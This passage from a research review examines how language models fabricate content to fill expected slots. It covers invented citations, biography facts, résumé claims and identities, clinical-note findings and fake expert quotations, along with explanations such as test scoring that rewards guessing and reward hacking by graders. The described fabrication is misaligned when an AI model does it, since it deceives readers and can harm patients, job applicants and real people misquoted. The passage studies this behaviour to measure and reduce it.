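The annual total also depends on two extrapolations. The researchers projected the final months of 2025 from an exponential curve, and they examined only a random 10% of the PubMed Central papers, although that archive supplies nearly two thirds of the August estimate. But a manual check supports the method. According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, eight students searched for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and the share they judged non-existent agreed with the estimates.

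The audit checks only titles, so it misses references that pair a real title with another work's authors, and the true number of false references is probably higher. It still gives some evidence about author names, which were 22.2% less likely in hallucinated references than in ordinary ones to match a real researcher working on a similar subject. When they did match, the researchers had published 68.8% more papers than those in comparable real references, so models apparently often use prominent names.

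A second audit, published in *The Lancet*, gives much lower figures. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that it found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The rate was about one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Both audits found a steep rise. Their figures probably differ partly because the *Lancet* audit counted individual fabricated references and verified only those with a DOI or PubMed number.

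Court filings are harder to audit because databases of US court decisions are less complete than those of scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which a leading law firm said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a filing. They expect such errors to be more common in legal filings than in science but did not measure how often they occur in filings.

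These audits can't show whether a reference template caused the errors. An author may have asked a chatbot for five references in a fixed style, or an assistant may have added one while rewriting a paragraph, and the published paper would look the same. The number of false references in print also depends on how people use the models. If $u$ is the share of references that authors take from a model, $q$ the share of those that are invented, and $s$ the share of inventions that authors and editors miss, then $R$ published references contain about

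$$R\,u\,q\,s$$

false ones. If authors took three times as many references from models while $q$ fell by half, the number in print would still rise by 50%. The share that people miss matters too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found much lower rates in papers with more authors, perhaps because more people had read the reference list.

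## Biographies, résumés and other genres with expected parts

Every citation style lists the parts of a reference. Readers also expect certain parts in longer texts, such as biographies and news stories, but a request for one usually doesn't list them. These expected parts make up the genre template.

Unlike a schema, a genre template isn't enforced. A biography that skips the subject's childhood is still a biography. A schema fixes the number of slots $n$ in the formula for the average number of fabrications, $(n-k)\,q$, but the writer of a biography can choose $n$. A model that knew three facts about someone could write three sentences and stop, making $n$ equal to $k$ and the number of fabrications zero.

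However, an omission looks like a defect. A recruiter may wonder about a résumé with no education section, and a clinical note with nothing under "Examination" looks as if the doctor forgot to complete it. The reader can't tell whether the missing part was unknown, irrelevant or forgotten. Some researchers therefore give models explicit permission to be brief. The biography prompt in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) includes the instruction "Brief biographies are fine, do not pad with guesses."

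Testing whether a genre template makes a model fabricate more means asking for the same information twice, once in the genre and once as a plain question. The survey-style citation prompts changed the genre and the number of references together, so they don't isolate the effect of genre. Two studies of biographies and similar texts come close to making this comparison. The evidence on résumés, clinical notes and news stories doesn't include such a comparison, so any genre effect there is an inference.

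### Checking a biography fact by fact

A biography usually mixes true and false statements, so calling the whole text right or wrong says little about it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that many later studies use. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with the prompt "Tell me a bio of" and a name. They then split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compared each fact with English Wikipedia. The score of a biography $y$ with the set of facts $A_y$ is the share that Wikipedia supports:

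$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported facts in } A_y}{|A_y|}.$$

Checking each fact separately matters because a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in a ChatGPT biography, compared with 42.5% for its predecessor InstructGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. An average ChatGPT biography had about 35 facts, of which roughly 11 were unsupported and a few more were irrelevant.

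ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for those who appear least often. This is what one would expect if the model wrote a full biography for everyone, even people it had learned little about. Everyone in the test has a Wikipedia page, so the results don't cover people such as a local dentist or a junior researcher, about whom a model may have learned nothing.

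The score leaves out biographies that the model declined to write. ChatGPT abstained for 14.2% of the people and InstructGPT for 0.5%, so ChatGPT's score probably benefits from skipping some of the hardest cases. A model can also raise its score by writing fewer facts, since the score doesn't reward completeness.

An unsupported claim may still be true. One of PerplexityAI's biographies says the actor Kang Ji-hwan "has donated money to various charities", which his Wikipedia page doesn't mention. Celebrity biographies often include such a sentence, so the model may well have added it to fit the template, but it could also be true. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people check 786 facts with full access to the internet. The automated version of FActScore matched their judgments only 70% of the time, mainly because it consults a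 single Wikipedia page. The biography part of HALOGEN, Ravichander and colleagues' benchmark, uses the same method and has the same weakness.

### Longer biographies

A genre also suggests a length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of length by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changing only the requested number of words. They checked the facts against Wikipedia first and then Google results, using a method they developed that agreed with human checkers 89% of the time. In 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the facts were supported, compared with 92.2% in 200-word biographies and 90.5% in those of about 500 words.

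These differences look small, but they understate how unreliable the added text is. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the words, and the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a short one, the error rate $x$ in the remaining 400 words follows from

$$\frac{100 \times 5.5\% + 400\,x}{500} = 9.5\%,$$

which gives 10.5%. The added text would then contain errors about twice as often as the first 100 words. A reader of the long version would meet nearly nine times as many errors in total.

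Biographies most likely become less accurate as they go on because the model runs out of facts it has learned well. Min and colleagues suggested that early errors might also cause later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this by putting a false detail into the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and letting GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as it was without the false detail (91.2% against 90.8%). Accuracy also fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. This suggests that the supply of known facts matters more than the length of the text.

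GPT-4o's scores are far higher than ChatGPT's 58.3%, though part of the difference comes from the more generous check. There seem to be no FActScore-style results for the models of late 2026. *KGHaluBench*, a newer benchmark by Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), adjusts its scores for how well known each subject is. The model must write an overview of about 200 words that includes three named details, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. A detail that the model leaves out counts as incorrect, just like a wrong one, so the accuracy score doesn't measure how often the model invented something.

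### The same facts asked one at a time

The study closest to the comparison needed here is *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers biographies, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. For each subject, the researchers requested the same facts both as separate short questions and in a single text that introduces the subject and covers a list of named aspects. Both prompts told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if none of its five attempts at the short question gave the right answer.

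The ten models almost never admitted that they didn't know something. On average, they expressed uncertainty about 3.1% of the unknown facts in short answers and 2.3% in the long text. Eight of the ten did so more often in short answers, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so more often in the long text. As with most of Usman's small models, the plain question already produced so many wrong answers that the longer format could hardly add more.

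A much larger gap appeared when Yang and colleagues taught two of the models to express uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of unknown facts for which each model did so.

| Method | Mistral-7B, short | Mistral-7B, long | Llama-3-8B, short | Llama-3-8B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Instruction and ten examples | 58.1 | 7.0 | 86.2 | 12.5 |
| Training on long answers | 58.1 | 37.8 | 71.3 | 40.7 |
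| Training on long and short answers | 28.1 | 43.1 | 38.1 | 34.2 |

With ten examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B identified more than half of the unknown facts as unknown when asked about them one at a time, but only 7% in the long text. It also correctly answered 67.5% of the short questions about known facts, so it wasn't expressing doubt about everything. Llama-3-8B's gap between short and long answers is harder to interpret, because with the examples it correctly answered only 23.4% of the short questions about known facts. Training on a mixture of short and long answers removed most of the gap for Llama-3-8B and reversed it for Mistral-7B.

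These results suggest that a model that has learned to answer a question with "I don't know" may still fill the same slot in a longer text. They aren't yet good evidence about genre, because the long request listed every part to include, which made it more like a schema in ordinary English than like "Tell me a bio of". Yang and colleagues had a good reason for this, since otherwise each model would have chosen different facts to write about. But their scoring sorts every aspect into correct, incorrect or uncertain, with no separate category for aspects left out without comment, which is the easiest way to avoid a fabrication in a real biography.

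The long text also caused a different kind of error, in which the models didn't correctly state facts they knew. GPT-3.5 correctly stated 97.4% of these facts in short answers but only 87.9% in the long text, and GPT-4's share fell from 95.1% to 87.2%. Someone who compared only the overall accuracy of the two formats could mistake these errors for fabrications.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares how accurately 16 small models answered 3,000 questions alone and in groups of five within a longer request. Nearly all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions alone. Within the longer request, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth, though part of that drop may be because the later questions were harder. When a model answered a question correctly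 in only one format, the correct answer usually came when the question was asked alone. The researchers treat these cases as failures to retrieve something the model had learned, which makes them ordinary errors more than fabrications. The study scores every answer as either correct or incorrect, so it can't show whether the longer request made a model less likely to answer "I don't know".

Accuracy also varied with the preceding answers, rising to 57% after four correct ones and falling to 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this to mean that errors lead to more errors and correct answers to more correct answers. But a model that has learned a lot about a topic will produce runs of correct answers anyway, and the false birth date had almost no effect on the rest of GPT-4o's biographies, though small models may be more easily affected by earlier errors.

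### Résumés rewritten for a job advertisement

Researchers can check the claims in a model-written résumé against the applicant's own document, so they don't have to work out what the model knows. For *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) wrote ten fictional résumés and paired each with two job advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé three times for each advertisement, for a total of 60 versions. The prompt neither encouraged invention nor warned against it.

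Of these, 58 (96.7%) contained at least one claim that the original didn't support, and the average résumé had 6.8. More than half of the unsupported claims (237 of 408) were entirely new, or about four per résumé. Most of the others changed an existing claim, such as a job title or the scope of a project, or added an item from Takano's list of plausible qualifications that the applicant lacked. Takano also counted the removal of a limiting word such as "basic", which is exaggeration more than fabrication. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, checked the résumés. It was right about 18 of the 20 that Takano also checked by hand, and its mistakes involved borderline exaggerations.

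The invented names are the clearest sign of a template's influence. Takano had left names and contact details out of the original résumés to protect privacy, but Sonnet invented an identity in 6 of the 60 rewritten versions, and in another 6 of 60 in a second batch with the same prompt. Nothing in the job advertisement called for a made-up name. Résumés normally start with a name, but a placeholder would have served the applicant better than an invented one.

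Each advertisement also required something the applicant didn't have, such as a certificate or experience with a tool. In the second batch, Sonnet implied that the applicant met this requirement in 47% of the cases Takano could measure. It was most likely to do so when the requirement resembled the applicant's real experience. For example, it presented marketing experience as experience in employer branding. By comparison, it added an average of only 0.35 qualifications per résumé when counting those that the applicant lacked and no advertisement had requested, though each applicant lacked several.

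This suggests that asking for a qualification makes a model more likely to invent it, but the requested and unrequested qualifications were different items. A fairer comparison would test the same qualification when it is requested and when it isn't. Takano's data may already allow this, because each résumé had two advertisements. One could check how often the model claimed a certificate that only the other advertisement required.

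Takano didn't ask the model plain questions about the applicants, such as "Which certificates does this person hold?" Sonnet would probably answer most of these correctly with the résumé in front of it. If so, the rewriting task caused nearly all of the invented certificates. When a second version of the prompt forbade unsupported additions, the average fell from 6.8 unsupported claims to 0.92, which suggests that the model could usually tell what the original contained. Half of the résumés still had at least one unsupported claim. Takano also corrected the second batch by hand, using a list of the applicant's true claims. This removed all the invented identities, but 75% of the corrected résumés still contained something unsupported.

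Takano's results also show why a truthful résumé can score lower than a partly invented one. The same judging model rated how well each résumé matched the job, ignoring whether it was true. Résumés from the original prompt scored 4.88 out of 5 and those from the stricter prompt 4.55, partly because invented qualifications fit the advertisement better. A developer who measured only the match would therefore favour the prompt that fabricates more. *ResumeFlow* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early tool for tailoring résumés, had already proposed measuring hallucination alongside the match with the job.

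People with two professions may face a higher risk. Takano counted 12 changes of role or scope across a dozen rewrites for a designer who also did web development, but 36 for someone who had worked in German law and in localization, the adaptation of products for other countries. The model rewrote some of the legal work as leading localization programmes. Takano used only one résumé for each combination of professions, so this result is tentative and needs further research.

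Newer models seem to invent less, but still a lot. Claude Fable 5 produced unsupported claims in 18 of 20 résumés, with an average of 4.65 per résumé. It invented no identities and claimed the missing requirement in only 2 of 19 cases. Takano didn't test cover letters. Their template could be even harder to fill honestly, because it calls for a reason for wanting the job, which a résumé doesn't usually contain.

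### Clinical notes

Clinical notes have more standardized headings than biographies. Many doctors use the SOAP format, which stands for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, have to put something under these headings or leave them out. If the doctor didn't examine the patient, there are no findings to report under "Examination".

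The most detailed evidence comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 consultation transcripts, using 18 set-ups. Doctors compared all 12,999 sentences with the transcripts and found hallucinations in 191 (1.47%). They judged 84 of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Only 82 of the 191 were fabrications, or about one for every five or six notes. The others included statements that contradicted the conversation and causes that nobody had mentioned.

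These rates are far lower than those for résumés. The transcript contained most of what the note needed, and many of the prompts forbade additions. The two studies also count differently, since a rewritten résumé is supposed to sell the applicant, which invites exaggeration.

Serious hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%), rather than under the examination heading. These figures add up to less than 37%, so they can't be shares of all serious hallucinations if these sections had the most, and only their order is safe to use. The plan is a plausible place for invention because readers expect every consultation to end with one. But it also contained contradictions of what the doctor had said, which a template doesn't explain.

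Asgari and colleagues also compared templates. One prompt listed headings and told GPT-4 to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" under any that the transcript did not cover. A later prompt used a SOAP template, allowed the model to omit empty sections, and added new style rules. Serious hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 across 25 notes, and serious omissions from 24 to 10. Permission to omit sections may have helped, but the template and style rules also changed, so it is hard to be sure, and a difference of three hallucinations could be chance.

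Other set-ups required JSON with every field present, again with "[NOT MENTIONED]" as an escape value. The first of these set-ups produced 4 hallucinations in 25 notes, and the last produced 3 in 25. A required field therefore doesn't have to cause many fabrications if the model can mark it as not mentioned and the source has most of the answers. The most hallucinations, 54, or more than a quarter of the study's total, came from a method unrelated to headings, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it.

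The team was testing prompts for its own product, so an independent replication would be useful. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, few studies of AI-written documents have checked so many sentences by hand.

Reports from clinics include more of the errors we would expect from a template. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported noticing at least one hallucination, which is different from the share of notes that contained one. Some of the hallucinations concerned weight, blood pressure, drug allergies, smoking or living arrangements, which are standard items in a medical history but which no one had discussed. The commentary *Beyond human ears* adds that AI scribes can document examinations that never took place, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

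A hospital project in Taiwan found a similar problem with numbers. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record. The team told the model not to add values and had nurses check every note, but still considered the risk too high. The team now displays vital signs directly and uses the model to summarize examination reports, where it seemed more reliable. This may mean that models invent more in numeric slots than in narrative ones, although the two tasks also used different information.

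Not every wrong value in a medical form is a fabrication. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, including nine dates of birth and several drug names. Many of these look like misheard or misread words. A more ambiguous error was recording a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", a common entry in that field. The scribe could have missed the allergy and filled in the usual value, or misinterpreted what the patient said.

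Standard phrases make it harder to decide what counts as a fabrication. A doctor who listens to a patient's chest and remarks that it sounds fine may expect the note to use the conventional wording for a normal examination. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) therefore tells its judging model to treat such wording as a normal part of documentation when it reflects what the doctor said. If nobody listened to the chest, the same wording is a fabrication. A checker who sees only the note can't distinguish these cases, and one who accepts standard phrases too readily will miss the fabrications that a template encourages.

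*JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a system that tries to avoid the problem by querying the conversation separately for each SOAP section, and suggests that this keeps the note closer to what people said. The system did better than the competition's baseline, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate queries. None of these clinical studies asked a model both to write the note and to answer a plain question about the same missing examination.

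### Quotations in news stories

News stories often quote an expert, and a model that writes a story without an interview to draw on has no real quotation to use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF contacted the site, the site published another story quoting an EFF executive director named Jared Cohen, who doesn't exist either, according to the EFF statement that Techdirt republished.

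The stories' subjects included police surveillance cameras, an obvious topic for a digital-rights group. But judging by their links, other stories concerned a man missing in Japan and someone's 3D model of a favourite character. It is hard to see why a reporter would have called EFF about those. A system that puts an expert quotation into every story would explain why EFF appears in them.

Real people can also be credited with invented quotations, much as real authors are credited with papers they never wrote. In an earlier post, EFF described a July 2025 WebProNews article that quoted Eva Galperin, who works at EFF, about a data breach. Galperin had never spoken to the site or given that quotation to anyone. This kind of fabrication is harder for readers to detect because a search for the name leads to a real expert in the right field.

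These cases are weak evidence about language models in general. EFF didn't establish which program wrote the stories, or even that a program wrote all of them, and nobody outside the site has seen the prompts. EFF found the cases because it recognised false statements about itself, so there is no count of the stories in which a model left the quotation out. The cases show that invented quotations reach readers, including some attributed to people whose existence an editor could have checked in a minute.

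### An experiment that would measure the genre effect

Researchers could measure the effect of a genre by using sources with a known gap: job histories that don't mention education, consultations without a physical examination, and reports of events on which nobody commented. The same model would receive each source with four different requests:

1. A plain question about the missing part, such as "Did the doctor examine the patient, and if so, what did they find?"
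2. The same question among others that cover every part of the note.
3. A request for the clinical note, with the usual headings.
4. The same request, with the examination heading marked "if mentioned", as in the prompt that *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) uses for clinical notes.

The difference between the second and third requests would be the genre effect, because both cover the same parts. The researchers would have to keep the answers to about the same length. Comparing the first request with the second would show how much asking for many things at once matters, and comparing the third with the fourth would show whether permission to omit a part is enough. The prompt in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) goes a little further, instructing the model to leave out the vital signs section and its heading if nobody discussed vital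 signs.

The scoring should distinguish between an invented finding, a statement that the information is missing, and an omission without comment. Biographies need an extra step because they have no source document. Researchers could first ask the model plain questions several times, as Yang and colleagues did, to find out which facts it can't reliably supply. They could then check what it writes about those facts in a biography.

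A hundred sources per request would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a rate near 50%. That is easily enough to detect an effect as large as the one required fields had on GPT-5.5, but not a change from 1% to 2%, which could still matter in a hospital that produces thousands of notes a week. The experiment would also need some sources that contain the part missing from the others. Otherwise, a model that never wrote an examination section would get a perfect score.

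## Why a model fills a slot instead of leaving it blank

A model may fill a slot when it has no answer for several reasons. Training texts may contain few blanks, tests may reward guesses, and post-training may reward models for complying with requests or for looking well informed. The request may also imply that an answer exists, or the format may leave no room to say otherwise. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the best one may differ between GPT-5.5 and a small open model.

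A good explanation of the format effect has to cover what the format changes as well as why models guess. Given the same input, GPT-5.5 hardly ever described the unseen crowd in Usman's prose condition but did so in every form that had no escape value.

### Training texts with few blanks

A base model learns to continue a document the way similar documents in its training text continue. Published documents seldom contain a blank where readers expect a fact. A biographer who can't find someone's birthday usually leaves out the sentence, and a writer who can't find a fourth paper to cite just lists three. When a model trained on such texts reaches a slot, it should give most of the probability to specific values rather than a blank, even if it never learned the right one.

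Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from any pattern. It applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often they are right. Pretraining tends to produce such models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of things that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next one will be new. About one birthday question in five will therefore concern someone whose birthday the model never saw. A model that imitates its training text will still answer with a date, which will nearly always be wrong.

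More blanks in the training text would lower the minimum error rate. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, 200 of which concern people whose birthday appears only once. The minimum error rate is then about 20%. Adding 1,000 statements that other people's birthdays are unknown would double the total but leave the 200 unchanged, so the minimum would fall to about 10%.

If a shortage of blanks were the main cause, base models should fabricate the most, because post-training often aims to reduce hallucination. Yet when Naboulsi asked for citations, three of the four base models fabricated far less than the post-trained ones. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because those three mostly ignored the request and cited nothing. Base models continue text, and reference lists rarely follow a question and an instruction. A fairer test would use a document in which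 the slot is already open, such as a bibliography that breaks off after the number 4. No published test of this kind seems to compare base and post-trained models.

The explanation could account for a format effect if people admit ignorance more often in prose than in forms. That is plausible, but real forms also contain plenty of entries like "N/A" and "unknown", and no one seems to have counted blanks by type of document. The explanation also fits GPT-5.5 badly. That model chose "insufficient evidence" every time the form offered it, so its training left it able to report missing information in a form.

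### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to leave slots blank, even though it first learned from texts without blanks. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that post-trained models still guess because most tests reward guessing.

Developers compare models by their scores on well-known benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a score. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher and seem like the better model.

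Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank such an answer below a fair one that contains a hallucination. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

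$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. (The paper pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.) With no penalty the threshold is zero, and even a random guess at a birthday is worth making.

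### What a blank costs in a form

A blank can also cost something in a form, because a missing value may make the record invalid and stop the program that needs it. The same reasoning covers this case. As an illustration, suppose that a right value earns 1 point, a blank costs $c$, and a wrong value costs $L$. Filling the slot is better than leaving it blank if

$$p - (1-p)L > -c, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{L-c}{1+L}.$$

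The table shows the threshold when a wrong value costs 3 points.

| Cost of a blank | Fill the slot if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 |

When a blank is penalized as heavily as a wrong value, any guess with some chance of being right is better than leaving the slot empty. A form can therefore make guessing the better choice by penalizing blanks, even if the evidence and the penalty for errors stay the same.

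The type of field also matters, because it affects the chance that a guess is right. A random choice among three equally common moods is right a third of the time. With $L = 3$, guessing a mood scores better than leaving a blank once the penalty for a blank exceeds about 1.7 points, whereas for a birthday the penalty must exceed 2.99. This might help explain why GPT-5.5, when Usman's form had no escape value, chose a mood for every untranscribed call but never made up a quotation, which would have had almost no chance of matching the customer's words.

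The calculation assumes that the grader catches every wrong value. If the grader catches only a share $d$ of them and gives the rest full credit, the threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{1+c}{d\,(1+L)}.$$

With $L = 3$ and no penalty for a blank, the threshold is 0.75 if the grader catches every wrong value, 0.5 if it catches half, and zero if it catches a quarter. Software that checks only whether a record fits its schema catches no wrong values, so training a model only to pass that check would never favor leaving a slot blank.

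There is little direct evidence that scoring causes models to fabricate. Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and two others, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. In a shorter account for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but mostly measure performance in a way that encourages guessing. The paper reprints a result for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This shows that post-training can damage calibration, but not that benchmark scores were the reason.

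Models also don't seem to apply the threshold when they answer. In Kim and Jung's test with no correct option, raising the penalty for a wrong answer barely changed how often models chose one. The formulas therefore describe what a good test-taker would do rather than what these models do. The argument about training could still hold, because a model can acquire a general habit of guessing without adjusting it to each test's rules.

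A more serious problem is that the argument applies to prose as well as forms. OpenAI presumably cares about GPT-5.5's benchmark scores, yet the model readily admitted ignorance in prose. One possible explanation is that tests resemble forms more than conversations. Half of the ten benchmarks include multiple-choice questions, so a model might learn to guess when it sees a list of options but not when someone asks it an open question. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, penalizing only one for wrong answers, and giving both the same questions in prose and in forms.

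### Training that rewards compliance or the look of support

Post-training also depends on graders, who may be people or other models. A grader can see immediately whether an answer cites sources but has to look each one up to check that it exists. If graders often skip that step, training will reward models for citing sources whether or not they are real. This would be a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to assess.

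Naboulsi tested this idea by comparing versions of the same models from different stages of training. For questions about real but obscure works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions. With three more checkpoints included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Post-training evidently made these models fabricate citations much more often, but that alone doesn't show that a reward for citing sources was responsible.

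Most of the rise in invented citations came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. After that stage, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times those of the base model. They reached 17 times after preference training, in which the model learns from a grader's comparisons of paired answers, and stayed there in the final stage. Citing also became more common at the first two stages. The smallest Llama model gave a citation in 21% of its answers as a base model, 62% after supervised fine-tuning, and 80% after preference training.

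The early rise is hard to explain as reward hacking, since nobody grades the model's own answers during supervised fine-tuning. The example answers may have contained many citations because their writers or editors liked them, but in that case the model learned to cite by imitation, not by exploiting a grader.

Naboulsi also predicted that, if post-training rewards the look of support, fabrication would rise most steeply for questions about obscure works. A model probably can't recall the reference for such a work, but a reference does exist, so a made-up one looks natural and is hard to spot. However, each stage of training raised the odds of fabrication by about the same factor for obscure works as for famous ones. The ratio of the two factors was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

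The experiment with twelve checkpoints had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi expected, so the null result was weak evidence against one. With fifteen checkpoints the chance rose to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. Training seems to have made these models more likely to invent citations in general, not especially where an invented citation would be most useful.

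In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless grader would favour the models that fabricate more. The grader was a simple preference model that used only the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. After being trained on data from Llama-based models, it compared 3,600 pairs of answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2 and rated the final version higher in 86% of them.

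Nearly all of this preference came from the number of citations. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number, the preference dropped to about 52%, and 856 of those pairs were ties. So a grader who counted references would favour the post-trained models, but there is no sign that convincing names or formatting would add much. The experiment doesn't show that the graders who trained these models counted references. The preference model also seems to have learned from an even mix of base and post-trained answers, which would make a preference for post-trained answers less surprising.

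Instruction-following explains these results equally well. A post-trained model has learned to do what people ask, so if someone asks for two citations and the model can recall only one, it has to make up another to comply fully. Fabrication would then rise sharply when the prompt asks for citations, and the rise would start with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches models to follow instructions. This explanation also gives no reason to expect the rise to be concentrated among obscure works.

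To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward. They could train two copies of a model on the same instructions and, for one copy only, check that the cited works exist before giving the reward. If that copy stopped inventing citations but still followed other instructions, the unchecked reward would be the likely cause. Naboulsi could not run this test because the study used finished checkpoints.

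Usman suggests a similar explanation for forms: developers train models to treat a schema as a strict requirement but abstention only as a preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. This fits GPT-5.5 well. It also explains why the form matters, since a model can admit ignorance in a prose answer and still comply with the request, but it fails to comply if it leaves the sentiment out of a record.

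The Claude models fit this pattern less well. When the forms about social media posts had no escape value, the smallest and largest of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8, mostly refused, while Sonnet 4.6 mostly invented values. Usman concludes that resistance to a form comes from training rather than size. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on three models, and Usman could observe only their behavior, not their training.

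A single tendency to comply can't explain all of the models' behaviour. Haiku invented a reaction in more than half of its prose answers but in none of the forms that lacked an escape value (an option for missing information). Compliance with a schema would produce the opposite pattern. On the same kind of form, Sonnet usually described the crowd but refused every time when the subject was an untranscribed call. If training taught Sonnet to put the schema first, it did so only for some subjects.

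### Questions that take an answer for granted

The question about a meeting between Nietzsche and James Watt implied that they had met, just as a field named `customer_sentiment` implies that the customer expressed a sentiment. Models may tend to accept what a request implies, which is usually sensible because most people ask about real things. But a model that accepts the implication will fill in a value instead of questioning whether there is one.

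Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with more than 60,000 made-up terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones to get examples such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and kept only those with no exact match in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Another model judged whether each answer abstained, and every answer that did not counted as a hallucination.

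Six open models hallucinated in 16.2% of their answers when asked whether something existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. So they often gave a meaning for something whose existence they would have denied if asked directly. This is fairly good evidence that a question's assumptions can increase fabrication, even when there is no form to fill in.

The best objection comes from the same study. Some models fabricated less on questions about when or where something originated than on direct questions about whether it existed, even though questions about origin assume existence just as much as questions about meaning do. The table shows hallucination rates in percent for a sample of the made-up terms.

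| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 33 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |

GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 fit the explanation well, since their rates rise sharply on every question that takes the term's existence for granted. Llama 3.1 does not, because its rate on dates is close to zero. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro also depends on the kind of term the researchers made up. For names of events, works and places, its rate was 29% on both questions about existence and questions about meaning.

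Jung and Gonen suggest that dates and places allow fewer plausible answers than meanings do. A model can also work out a meaning from the parts of a term. Someone who recognises levamisole as a drug can make a sensible guess at what "levamisole dermatitis", one of the made-up terms, means, but can't use the name in the same way to guess when doctors first described it. Some of the answers about meaning may therefore be reasonable guesses that the model failed to label as such.

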